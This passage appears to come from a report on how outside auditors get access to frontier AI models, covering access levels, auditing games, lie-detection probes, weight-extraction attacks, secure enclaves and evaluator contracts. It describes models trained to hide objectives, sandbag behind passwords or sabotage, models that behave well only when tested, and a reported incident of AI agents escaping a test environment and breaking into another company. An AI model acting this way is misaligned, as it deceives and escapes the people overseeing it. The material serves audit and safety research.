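| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on their own data; change how it picks words; see word probabilities and the filters' responses | How the model connects to tools, its settings in use, how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
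| AL3 | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards any goal they choose; test the filters separately | What the training data contain, full reports of internal tests, the software that runs the model as an agent | More than 20 working days |

AL1 is black-box access, but it offers far more than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 grey-box access, but it doesn't include activations, so an evaluator at that level can't run a probe.

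They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. Practice was well behind this when they wrote in January 2026. Two outside evaluators had received less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

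Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. They say a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. If they are right, a developer who withholds activations generally can't make up for it by offering another kind of access.

### Finding planted faults

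Researchers test audit methods with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and others try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Its makers had also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), access to weights and training data led to success, while access through an interface alone did not.

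The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. If so, a developer might have enabled the same discovery by letting auditors search the data without sharing the activations. Separating the effects of the data and the weights would have required one team with only the data and another with only the weights. The losing team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. When researchers plant an objective, the data they use to plant it contain evidence of it, but an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

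Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only use ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

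The best tools were black-box. In each, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and the agent read the results. One tool made the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0 per cent. Success was 53.2 per cent with a tool that made the model write the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent with one that supplied the opening words of the model's reply.

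White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

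One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when another tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

These results are good evidence that white-box tools aren't always better, but they aren't a fair test of what a skilled person could do with them. On a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder correctly found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. The tools that did best require permissions that a normal chat window doesn't give, such as writing the start of the model's reply. A developer would have to grant these permissions, but could do so without exposing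 any activations. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

All 56 models in the benchmark had something for auditors to find, so it didn't measure how often they would falsely accuse an innocent model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the innocent models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

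The auditors classified only one of five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes, and two of five once they could also train the models. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's real answers. Probes were more promising and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

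Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor couldn't safely use an improvement to accuse a developer of hiding something. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be mainly needs to measure its full performance. This method requires fine-tuning access, which AL2 includes, but not access to activations.

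Concealment makes these audits difficult. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's own audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two models that were not saboteurs.

### Access, data and compute compared

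The games compare tools, but they don't show how much access an auditor needs or whether something else could replace it. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure this. They trained a small neural network to carry out an audit, and repeated this with different amounts of three resources:

- Access ran from the model's output alone, through the scores or probabilities behind the output, to the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
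- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute meant the size of the auditor's own network.

If two combinations give equally good results, an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. One was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

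With enough queries, an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates from a model's outputs, without knowing how the model reached its decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. If the auditor tests 50 applicants from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 percentage point.

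Another task was to detect falsified responses. The auditor sends an application, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the usual metric for probes. Suppose a detector gives three falsified responses suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a falsified and an honest response, the falsified one has the higher score in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

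When auditors saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, which looks the same whichever application produced it, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the level of guessing, however much data or compute they had. Averaged over the amounts of data and compute, the score behind the prediction added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains input details that later layers discard.

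These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, and the models were tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input. The developer in the experiment handed over real activations, though from the wrong input. A more determined developer could try to fabricate the activations too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing a single answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

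The task closest to current concerns was detecting lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues used four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC scores were:

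| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Auditors with 100 labelled transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Collecting 30 times as many labelled transcripts could be expensive. Auditors did best with both the larger set of transcripts and the activations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could provide nearly all the benefit by sharing the activations of one layer near the output.

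Access helped more with some models than with others. Auditors using the replies alone reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

These detectors worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to an average of 0.67 on others. In one new setting, where pressure to avoid harm led the model to change its normal answer, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original kind usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too.

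A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. The auditor never saw that instruction, but it may have left traces in the activations. On Llama, the probes' performance dropped least on a kind of lie that can also involve such an instruction.

The scores plotted in the study overstate how well a real auditor would do, because each is the best of 64 runs for a given combination of resources, and a real auditor wouldn't know which of the 64 detectors was best. "Compute" here also refers only to detector size. Making the detector 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts, but auditors can also use computing power to try more situations.

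That second use of compute can matter a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days on the only outside investigation, and they couldn't query the main model involved. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports a later attempt to reproduce the four steps of the incident with another model, GLM 5.2. One copy of the model invented situations and simulated the surroundings, while another copy acted in them. This produced all four kinds of misbehaviour without any use of internals, though some steps took far more trials than others and a single step accounted for most of the cost. The first copy had a description of each behaviour it was meant to provoke, so the result shows what compute can do when auditors know what they are looking for.

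### Can tests show that a fault is absent?

Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, which is much harder to provide than evidence that it has one. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden objectives, because a model that hides one whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model that never had one. They accept that such tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability.

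If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts reveal no misbehaviour, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases. With 300,000 prompts, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. These limits apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests. If it detects tests and behaves well in them, the limits apply only to tests, however many prompts the auditor tries.

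Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that aviation and medicine manage well with tests and careful safety arguments. They say that people understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than they understand how AI models fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen. Their reply seems right for a model that might be deceiving its examiners, because such a model could change its behaviour when it is inspected, and an aircraft can't.

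One proposal is to add three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that the model refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe would show whether the model recognises the relevant requests. Switching off parts of the model would show whether its refusals depend on them. A comparison with the model before safety training would show whether that training created the mechanism. The probe would have to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples held back from its training. An outside checker would repeat all three tests and publish the result whether or not the model passed.

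The results on unfamiliar lies are a serious problem for that threshold. Goyal and colleagues' probes would easily pass, with scores of 0.98 or 0.99, if the held-back examples resembled the training examples, but they would fail on new kinds of lie, where they averaged 0.67. Whether a developer passes could therefore depend mostly on who chooses the examples. The checker should choose them and include kinds of concealment that the developer hasn't seen, though current probes might then fail routinely.

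The argument against behavioural tests also applies to probes. If a model deceives people in a way that doesn't activate the pattern a probe has learned, the probe's readings will look like those from an honest model. Seth and Sankarapu regard a version of this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and they want three kinds of evidence so that no single kind is decisive. Agreement among the three would help, because a model would have to evade all of them, but it still wouldn't prove that the model has no hidden objective.

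They also overstate the support from Anthropic's auditing game by crediting interpretability tools with the winning teams' success, since those teams also had the training data. They say they would substantially revise their view if internal evidence were no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from ones that hide their misalignment. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues already suggest that it may be no better, although finding a planted behaviour is a different task from certifying that none exists.

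Their criticism of behavioural testing still holds, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that access to internals can currently fill the gaps those tests leave. Behavioural tests remain useful because a model has to recognise them and hide its behaviour in all of them to avoid detection. Many of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* showed up in ordinary conversation.

### Which audits need internals

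An audit for discrimination mostly needs queries to the model. A regulator that demanded activations for such an audit would increase the risk of leaks and gain little accuracy. It would do better to secure many queries and the right to choose them.

To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, auditors need time, versions of the model without safety training, and permission to fine-tune. AL2 covers all of this. White-box access can make the search more efficient and may reveal failures that prompts miss, so it is worth having when a mistake would have severe consequences. But an evaluator with access to activations and five days would probably do worse than one with permission to fine-tune and two months.

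Auditors need more than the model's answers to detect falsified responses. Activations help, but the developer supplies those too, so they are safest to rely on when combined with attestation or other proof that they came from the right model and input. Auditors can also send the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

To find hidden objectives, auditors should ask for the training data and permission to prompt the model in any way before they ask for full white-box access. Internals still help auditors decide where to look. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent in *AuditBench* found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It did better with two of the black-box tools, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each, but on a real model an auditor can't know in advance which tool will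 work.

Access to internals has its clearest advantage in detecting a known kind of lie, especially when labelled examples are scarce. The auditor's probe may need access to only one layer, which is far less than AL3 and easier for a developer to provide. The auditor should still test the probe on other kinds of lie before relying on it.

No level of access currently allows an auditor to certify that a model has no hidden objective. Laws should require, and safety reports should include, a narrower statement of which objectives the auditors looked for, what access and methods they used, and how often those methods found similar objectives planted on purpose.

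## Technical ways to give access without handing over the model

An auditor who wants to train a lie detector may need the activations from only one layer. A developer can supply them without sharing the weights, but it has to decide where the auditor's code runs and which data leave its servers. These decisions largely determine what the auditor can study and what a careless or dishonest auditor could take away.

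### The least access that serves a task

Developers willing to open their models to outsiders usually want to give only the access the work requires. To find out how much that is, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classified 66 AI safety papers by the kinds of access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Research task | Least access that serves much of it |
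|---|---|
| Measuring what a model does | Automated prompting, preferably with fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities |
| Changing how a model behaves | Several kinds of fine-tuning, sets of related models, details of the architecture and training |
| Testing resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, gradients |
| Explaining how a model works inside | Reading and changing weights and activations |

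None of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample relied on a company's interface alone. They used open models or models that the researchers' own organisations had built.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build special interfaces for researchers, but they left internals out because weights and activations are sensitive and the methods for using them were immature. The second reason has weakened since 2023, as Google and Anthropic now run probes on their own products.

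Researchers can also work with internals they never see. They can train a probe on activations without looking at the values, or switch off part of a model without knowing its values. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much this indirect work could achieve. One thought it could reveal some of a model's structure, while another objected that it would still give away a lot about the architecture.

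### A research interface that returns activations

In the simplest arrangement, the outsider sends prompts and names a layer. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the interface returns that layer's activations along with the answer.

The amount of data that comes back depends on the design. Suppose an auditor sends 100 transcripts of 500 tokens each to a model whose activations are 8,000 numbers long, at two bytes per number:

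- every activation from one layer: 100 × 500 × 8,000 × 2 = 800 million bytes
- one average per transcript: 100 × 8,000 × 2 = 1.6 million bytes
- only the scores from the auditor's probe: 100 numbers

Returning less information also limits the research. An average doesn't show where in a transcript the model lied, and an auditor who gets only scores can't use them to build a better probe.

Scores also protect the activations less than they seem to if the auditor can choose the probe's direction. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (2, 1, 0). An auditor who asks for readings along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gets 2, 1 and 0, which is the whole activation. Recovering an activation of 8,000 numbers takes 8,000 readings, which a program can request quickly. A developer should therefore limit how many numbers an auditor receives in each reply and over the whole project.

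Activations are sensitive partly because they contain information about the weights. Bucknall and Trager state that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could approximate its weights without much difficulty. They cite no experiment on a large model, but the claim is plausible, because the weights are the main unknowns once someone knows a layer's inputs and outputs. An auditor who sees the activations of only one layer has much less to work with than one who sees them all.

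### Part of a model recovered through its interface

Outsiders have recovered some weights without seeing any activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the interface OpenAI sold to ordinary customers to recover the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. This layer turns the final activation into a score for each possible next word. The copies were nearly identical to the real layers, apart from an unknown change of axes. The researchers also learned that the two models' activations were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

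For two versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers recovered only the length of the activations, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, respectively. OpenAI, which had approved the work in advance, confirmed that the lengths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5. The researchers deleted the data they had taken, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

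The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model that Carlini and colleagues also tested, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. So the attack is not evidence that customers can steal a whole model through its interface. But OpenAI had not meant to reveal any of its weights, and another team discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so developers can misjudge what an interface reveals.

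The leak came through features that let customers see and adjust word probabilities, which also have many legitimate uses. Five months earlier, Bucknall and Trager had recommended that research interfaces show these probabilities. If a developer withdraws them from everyone, honest evaluators lose a useful measurement. A better option is to keep them for identified researchers and limit the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that query limits are awkward on a public service, because the provider would have to pool records from all its customers to catch one person using many accounts. This is much less of a problem with a dozen evaluators the laboratory knows by name.

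### Remote experiments on hosted models

An outsider can also send the whole experiment to the model. Researchers can do this with NNsight, which is free software, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service led by Northeastern University. A researcher writes ordinary code, and NNsight converts it into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF with the prompt. NDIF's computers carry out these operations during the model's computation and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

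*NNsight and NDIF* gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher's code sets three neurons in one layer to 10 and saves the output. Changing the neurons reverses the meaning of the model's answer, from "truth" to a word like "lie". The researcher doesn't have to download the model's 8 billion weights, and in this experiment receives none of its internal activations.

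NDIF keeps its models loaded and shares them among many users, so nobody has to wait for a model to start. In tests on models with up to 66 billion weights, experiments ran faster on NDIF than on the researchers' own cluster when the model had at least 3 billion weights. NDIF was also much faster than Petals, an older system that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then receives them back. Running experiments on the server that holds the model therefore saves time and means fewer activations leave the server.

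Leakage hardly matters on NDIF at present, because it hosts open models that anyone can download. On a closed model, the risk of leakage would depend on what users could save. NNsight was designed to let researchers run any experiment they could run on their own model, including ones that use gradients or change weights. NDIF gives users a copy of the weights to work on, which stops one person's experiment from interfering with another's, but a copy of secret weights is as sensitive as the original. A service for closed models would have to block requests to save weights, cap the activations each user could take, and look for code designed to get around the caps.

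*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) urged the American government to develop a technical standard for this kind of access. Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both have an interest in the outcome. The paper states in one place that the design rules out copying, and in another that it can minimise the risk when combined with monitoring and network security. The more cautious claim is right, given what Carlini and colleagues recovered from interfaces that revealed much less.

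Bau and colleagues also complained that researchers were studying reasoning in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to its reasoning models' computations. OpenAI has since released the weights of gpt-oss, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 20-billion-weight version alongside Llama 3.1 405B. The complaint still applies to OpenAI's strongest models.

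### Secure enclaves

With a research interface or a remote experiment, the developer can see the auditor's prompts and could train a later model on them. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read, so it can protect both sides' secrets. The developer loads encrypted weights and the auditor sends encrypted tests. Before supplying their keys, both sides use attestation to check that the chip is running the program they agreed on. Only the agreed results leave the enclave, such as a score or a set of probe readings.

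The results can still leak information about the model, and if the agreed program has a flaw, it could return more than anyone intended. Attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from enclaves by exploiting faults in the hardware or measuring how long operations take. Both sides also have to approve each new program, which suits a fixed test much better than open-ended research.

Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. In January 2026, they thought such privacy-preserving tools would probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies could rely on them at scale.

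### On-site work

Instead of sending code, an outside organisation can send a person to work on the developer's computers. The person leaves with what they remember and any notes and results the developer allows out. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms, escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file a visitor opens.

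On-site work is well suited to exploration, because an evaluator who finds a strange feature can steer it the same day without waiting for anyone to approve a new program. Know-how is the main thing that can leak. An evaluator who works for several laboratories may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and they keep what they have learned after their account is deleted.

An evaluator could also misuse the model itself. Charnock and colleagues give the example of someone using a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker would need only the model's answers, which remote access provides.

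### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The auditor sends a question, such as how many of 1,000 prompts the model refuses. The developer runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing any weights.

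The same method could prove claims about internals, for example that a particular probe gave a reading of 0.6 at a particular layer. This would address the problem Goyal and colleagues studied, in which a developer returns real activations from the wrong input. The proof reveals almost nothing beyond the answer, so this option leaks the least information.

These proofs are also the least flexible option, because the auditor must know in advance exactly what to ask. The developer usually sees the prompts, so they can't be used as a secret test again. A valid proof also doesn't show that the probe is any good, or that customers are using the model the developer committed to. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models. Charnock and colleagues include these proofs among the tools that need to become more efficient.

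### What laboratories have used so far

Frontier laboratories have already run remote experiments on their own models. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which let its researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so users can't safely share a model and each needs a separate copy, which is expensive. A laboratory would have even more reason to worry about arbitrary code from outsiders. NDIF's developers designed it to avoid this problem, and they think companies could adopt the approach for closed models.

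Laboratories have so far preferred to work with a few trusted outsiders. The main examples are METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, and Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models. The largest burden is probably staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people who know how to set up the safeguards, and that those people may be busy with other work.

The best available figure for the cost of a shared service is the $9 million that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted to Northeastern University for NDIF. That is little compared with what the leading laboratories spend on computing, although a service for their largest models would cost more to run and much more to secure. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for a large laboratory to refuse remote experiments, and security is a better one.

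### Filtering by feature

A service that offers features to its users can withhold some of them. Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs, and invited safety researchers to request access to the withheld features by email.

Some exception of this kind is necessary because harmful features are among the most useful for safety work. Someone who wants to detect malicious code needs to read the relevant feature but doesn't need to amplify it. A more precise filter would let customers read such a feature or turn it down, and block only attempts to amplify it.

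Users may also be able to rebuild a removed feature from the ones that remain. Suppose the direction v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) stands for a dangerous concept, and the service removes it but leaves the harmless directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A user who turns these up by 3 and 4 adds (0, 3, 4), which is 5v. Real catalogues contain thousands of overlapping features, so a filter has to check the combined change to the activations as well as the name of each feature.

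Ember ran open-weight Llama models, so its filter mostly made misuse less convenient, since anyone with the weights could look for the missing directions themselves. Users of a closed model couldn't do that, so it would matter much more who draws up the list. In its statement, Goodfire gives the categories and promises to consider requests carefully, but doesn't explain who selected the features or what test they used. That may be good enough for a small company's product, but if the developer of a widely used closed model explained as little, it could label a merely embarrassing feature unsafe, such as one for flattering users or for favouring the company's owner.

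An outside reviewer could check such a list by sampling. Suppose a catalogue has 60,000 features and the company withholds 600. If the reviewer examines 300 of the withheld features and finds 30 harmless, about 10 per cent of the withheld features don't need to be restricted. If the reviewer also examines 3,000 of the remaining features and finds none harmful, the catalogue could still contain up to about 60 harmful ones, at 95 per cent confidence. The reviewer would have to turn the features up and watch what the model does, since a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Trying to rebuild some of the withheld directions would also make sense.

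The reviewer needs to see the full list, but the criteria, the number of features withheld and the error rates could be enough for the public. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research should decide which outside projects get access. The same board could approve the list and hear complaints about it.

### Credentials and public research services

Access can also depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes verifying users because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and people can lie about themselves in a prompt. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories, and users would need verified credentials to receive answers in the high-risk ones. Everyday questions would require no check, but a question about how antibodies recognise a virus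 might require affiliation with a recognised research facility. A third party would confirm the affiliation through the person's work email and an authorised representative.

The proposal is conceptual and concerns a model's answers, but a developer could apply it to internals by sorting operations instead of topics. Anyone might see a few feature readings for their own prompts, while reading activations would require a verified affiliation and steering the model would require an approved project. Bucknall and Trager propose similar tiers, in which researchers get more sensitive access as they establish greater trust.

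Credentials show who someone is but not what they will do. They also favour people at well-known institutions over independent researchers, who may be just as competent. Wybitul acknowledges unequal access as a drawback, along with the loss of privacy and the inconvenience of mistaken refusals. A developer that runs the checks on access to its own model can also turn away its critics and call this a security decision.

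A public research service gives that decision to someone else. NDIF is free for research and, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, runs on publicly supported computing resources. But Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that users need an educational affiliation and must accept a service agreement and briefly describe their intended use. Model providers also keep some control, because people can use only the models on NDIF that the provider has authorised them to use.

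The main weakness of public services is that they can host only what developers release. Public computing services also don't necessarily give access to model internals. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes a national laboratory's new service as a way for Department of Energy researchers to analyse data and get predictions from AI models, which is different from studying the models themselves.

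The two approaches could be combined: a public body could check credentials and select projects, and the experiments could then run on the developer's own servers. The developer would keep its weights but would not choose who examines them. Bucknall and Trager consider a trusted intermediary like this, but warn that it could make AI research harder to enter or further concentrate power in the leading companies. The public body's rules would have to let people without prestigious employers qualify.

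### Evidence for decisions about access

All of these schemes require someone to judge how dangerous each kind of access is. Kembery and colleagues argue that decision-makers have little data on this and rely mostly on theoretical risks and benefits. Evidence that a model is safe to use through a chat window doesn't settle whether outsiders should be able to read or change its activations.

Too much access can make safeguards easier to defeat, while too little can delay safety research or prevent speakers of less common languages from fine-tuning a model that serves them badly. Kembery and colleagues therefore want evaluators to repeat their tests of harmful abilities and safeguards under different kinds of access, with both experts and beginners. They also want companies to publish their criteria for widening or withdrawing access.

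Suppose a team of testers completes 10 of 100 harmful tasks through chat, 11 when it can also read activations, and 40 when it can steer the model. The developer would have good reason to offer read access fairly widely and reserve steering for a few approved projects. The developer would also need similar figures for the benefits, such as how many planted faults auditors find with each kind of access. *AuditBench* provides some of these figures, and they don't support the assumption that more access always helps.

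Evaluators should also test combinations of permissions, because one permission can reveal information that the limits on another were supposed to protect. The attack by Carlini and colleagues was about ten times cheaper when a customer could combine two features of the interface, so a developer who tested each feature separately would have underestimated the risk.

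## The terms on which laboratories admit outside evaluators

Research interfaces and on-site desks help only the evaluators a laboratory admits by contract. The contract sets what they can read, whom they can question and how much of their findings they can publish. These terms became a public dispute in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outsiders.

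### How a contract divides the powers

An evaluator's access depends on the scope of the examination, meaning the models, records and periods it covers. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR used the models through an interface and received no activations.

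A laboratory can approve or reject each member of an outside evaluator's team, and it can choose which of its own employees the team may speak to. Employees may know about problems that nobody has written down, so this choice can matter as much as which files the team may see.

Confidentiality clauses limit what evaluators can publish. A non-disclosure agreement typically forbids an evaluator to reveal a company's private information without the company's consent. The company may also have the right to delete passages from a report or to approve it. Approval is the stronger right because it lets the company block the whole report. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR posted.

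The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were looser. METR sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. But the companies could remove private information about themselves, and any of them could have left the project partway through for any reason, so they had less need for a veto over the text.

Readers can judge an evaluator's report much better if the evaluator may disclose that the company removed something from it. Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems and the company deletes three as confidential. If the evaluator can't mention the deletions, it publishes seven problems in a report that looks complete. The right to disclose them lets it tell readers that three are missing and whether they would change the conclusion. Readers still can't check the three, but they will trust the company somewhat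 less with each deletion, which gives it a reason to delete less.

METR's practice on disclosing redactions has varied. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had redacted, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective.

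### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July breach of Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they found gaps in the data and ended up making three visits totaling six days, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have based their report on an incomplete record.

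People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much access outside evaluators should have. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, says he warned that METR wouldn't get enough access. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports both positions.

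More access alone wouldn't have been enough, because the three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators said these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI redacted private information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction choices. OpenAI could influence the report without threatening anyone because the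 evaluators knew they would need permission again.

METR and Redwood each had one researcher in a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

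### The September pledges

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

An embedded evaluator is supposed to have an employee's access and an outside critic's freedom to publish. The evaluator needs both, because an ordinary employee can't publish the internal material they read, and an ordinary outside critic sees little of it.

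The argument for embedding evaluators is mostly about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so at a much earlier stage of development, so tests of a final version could not have caught them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and evaluators cannot learn about these procedures by prompting the model.

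### Three dismissals

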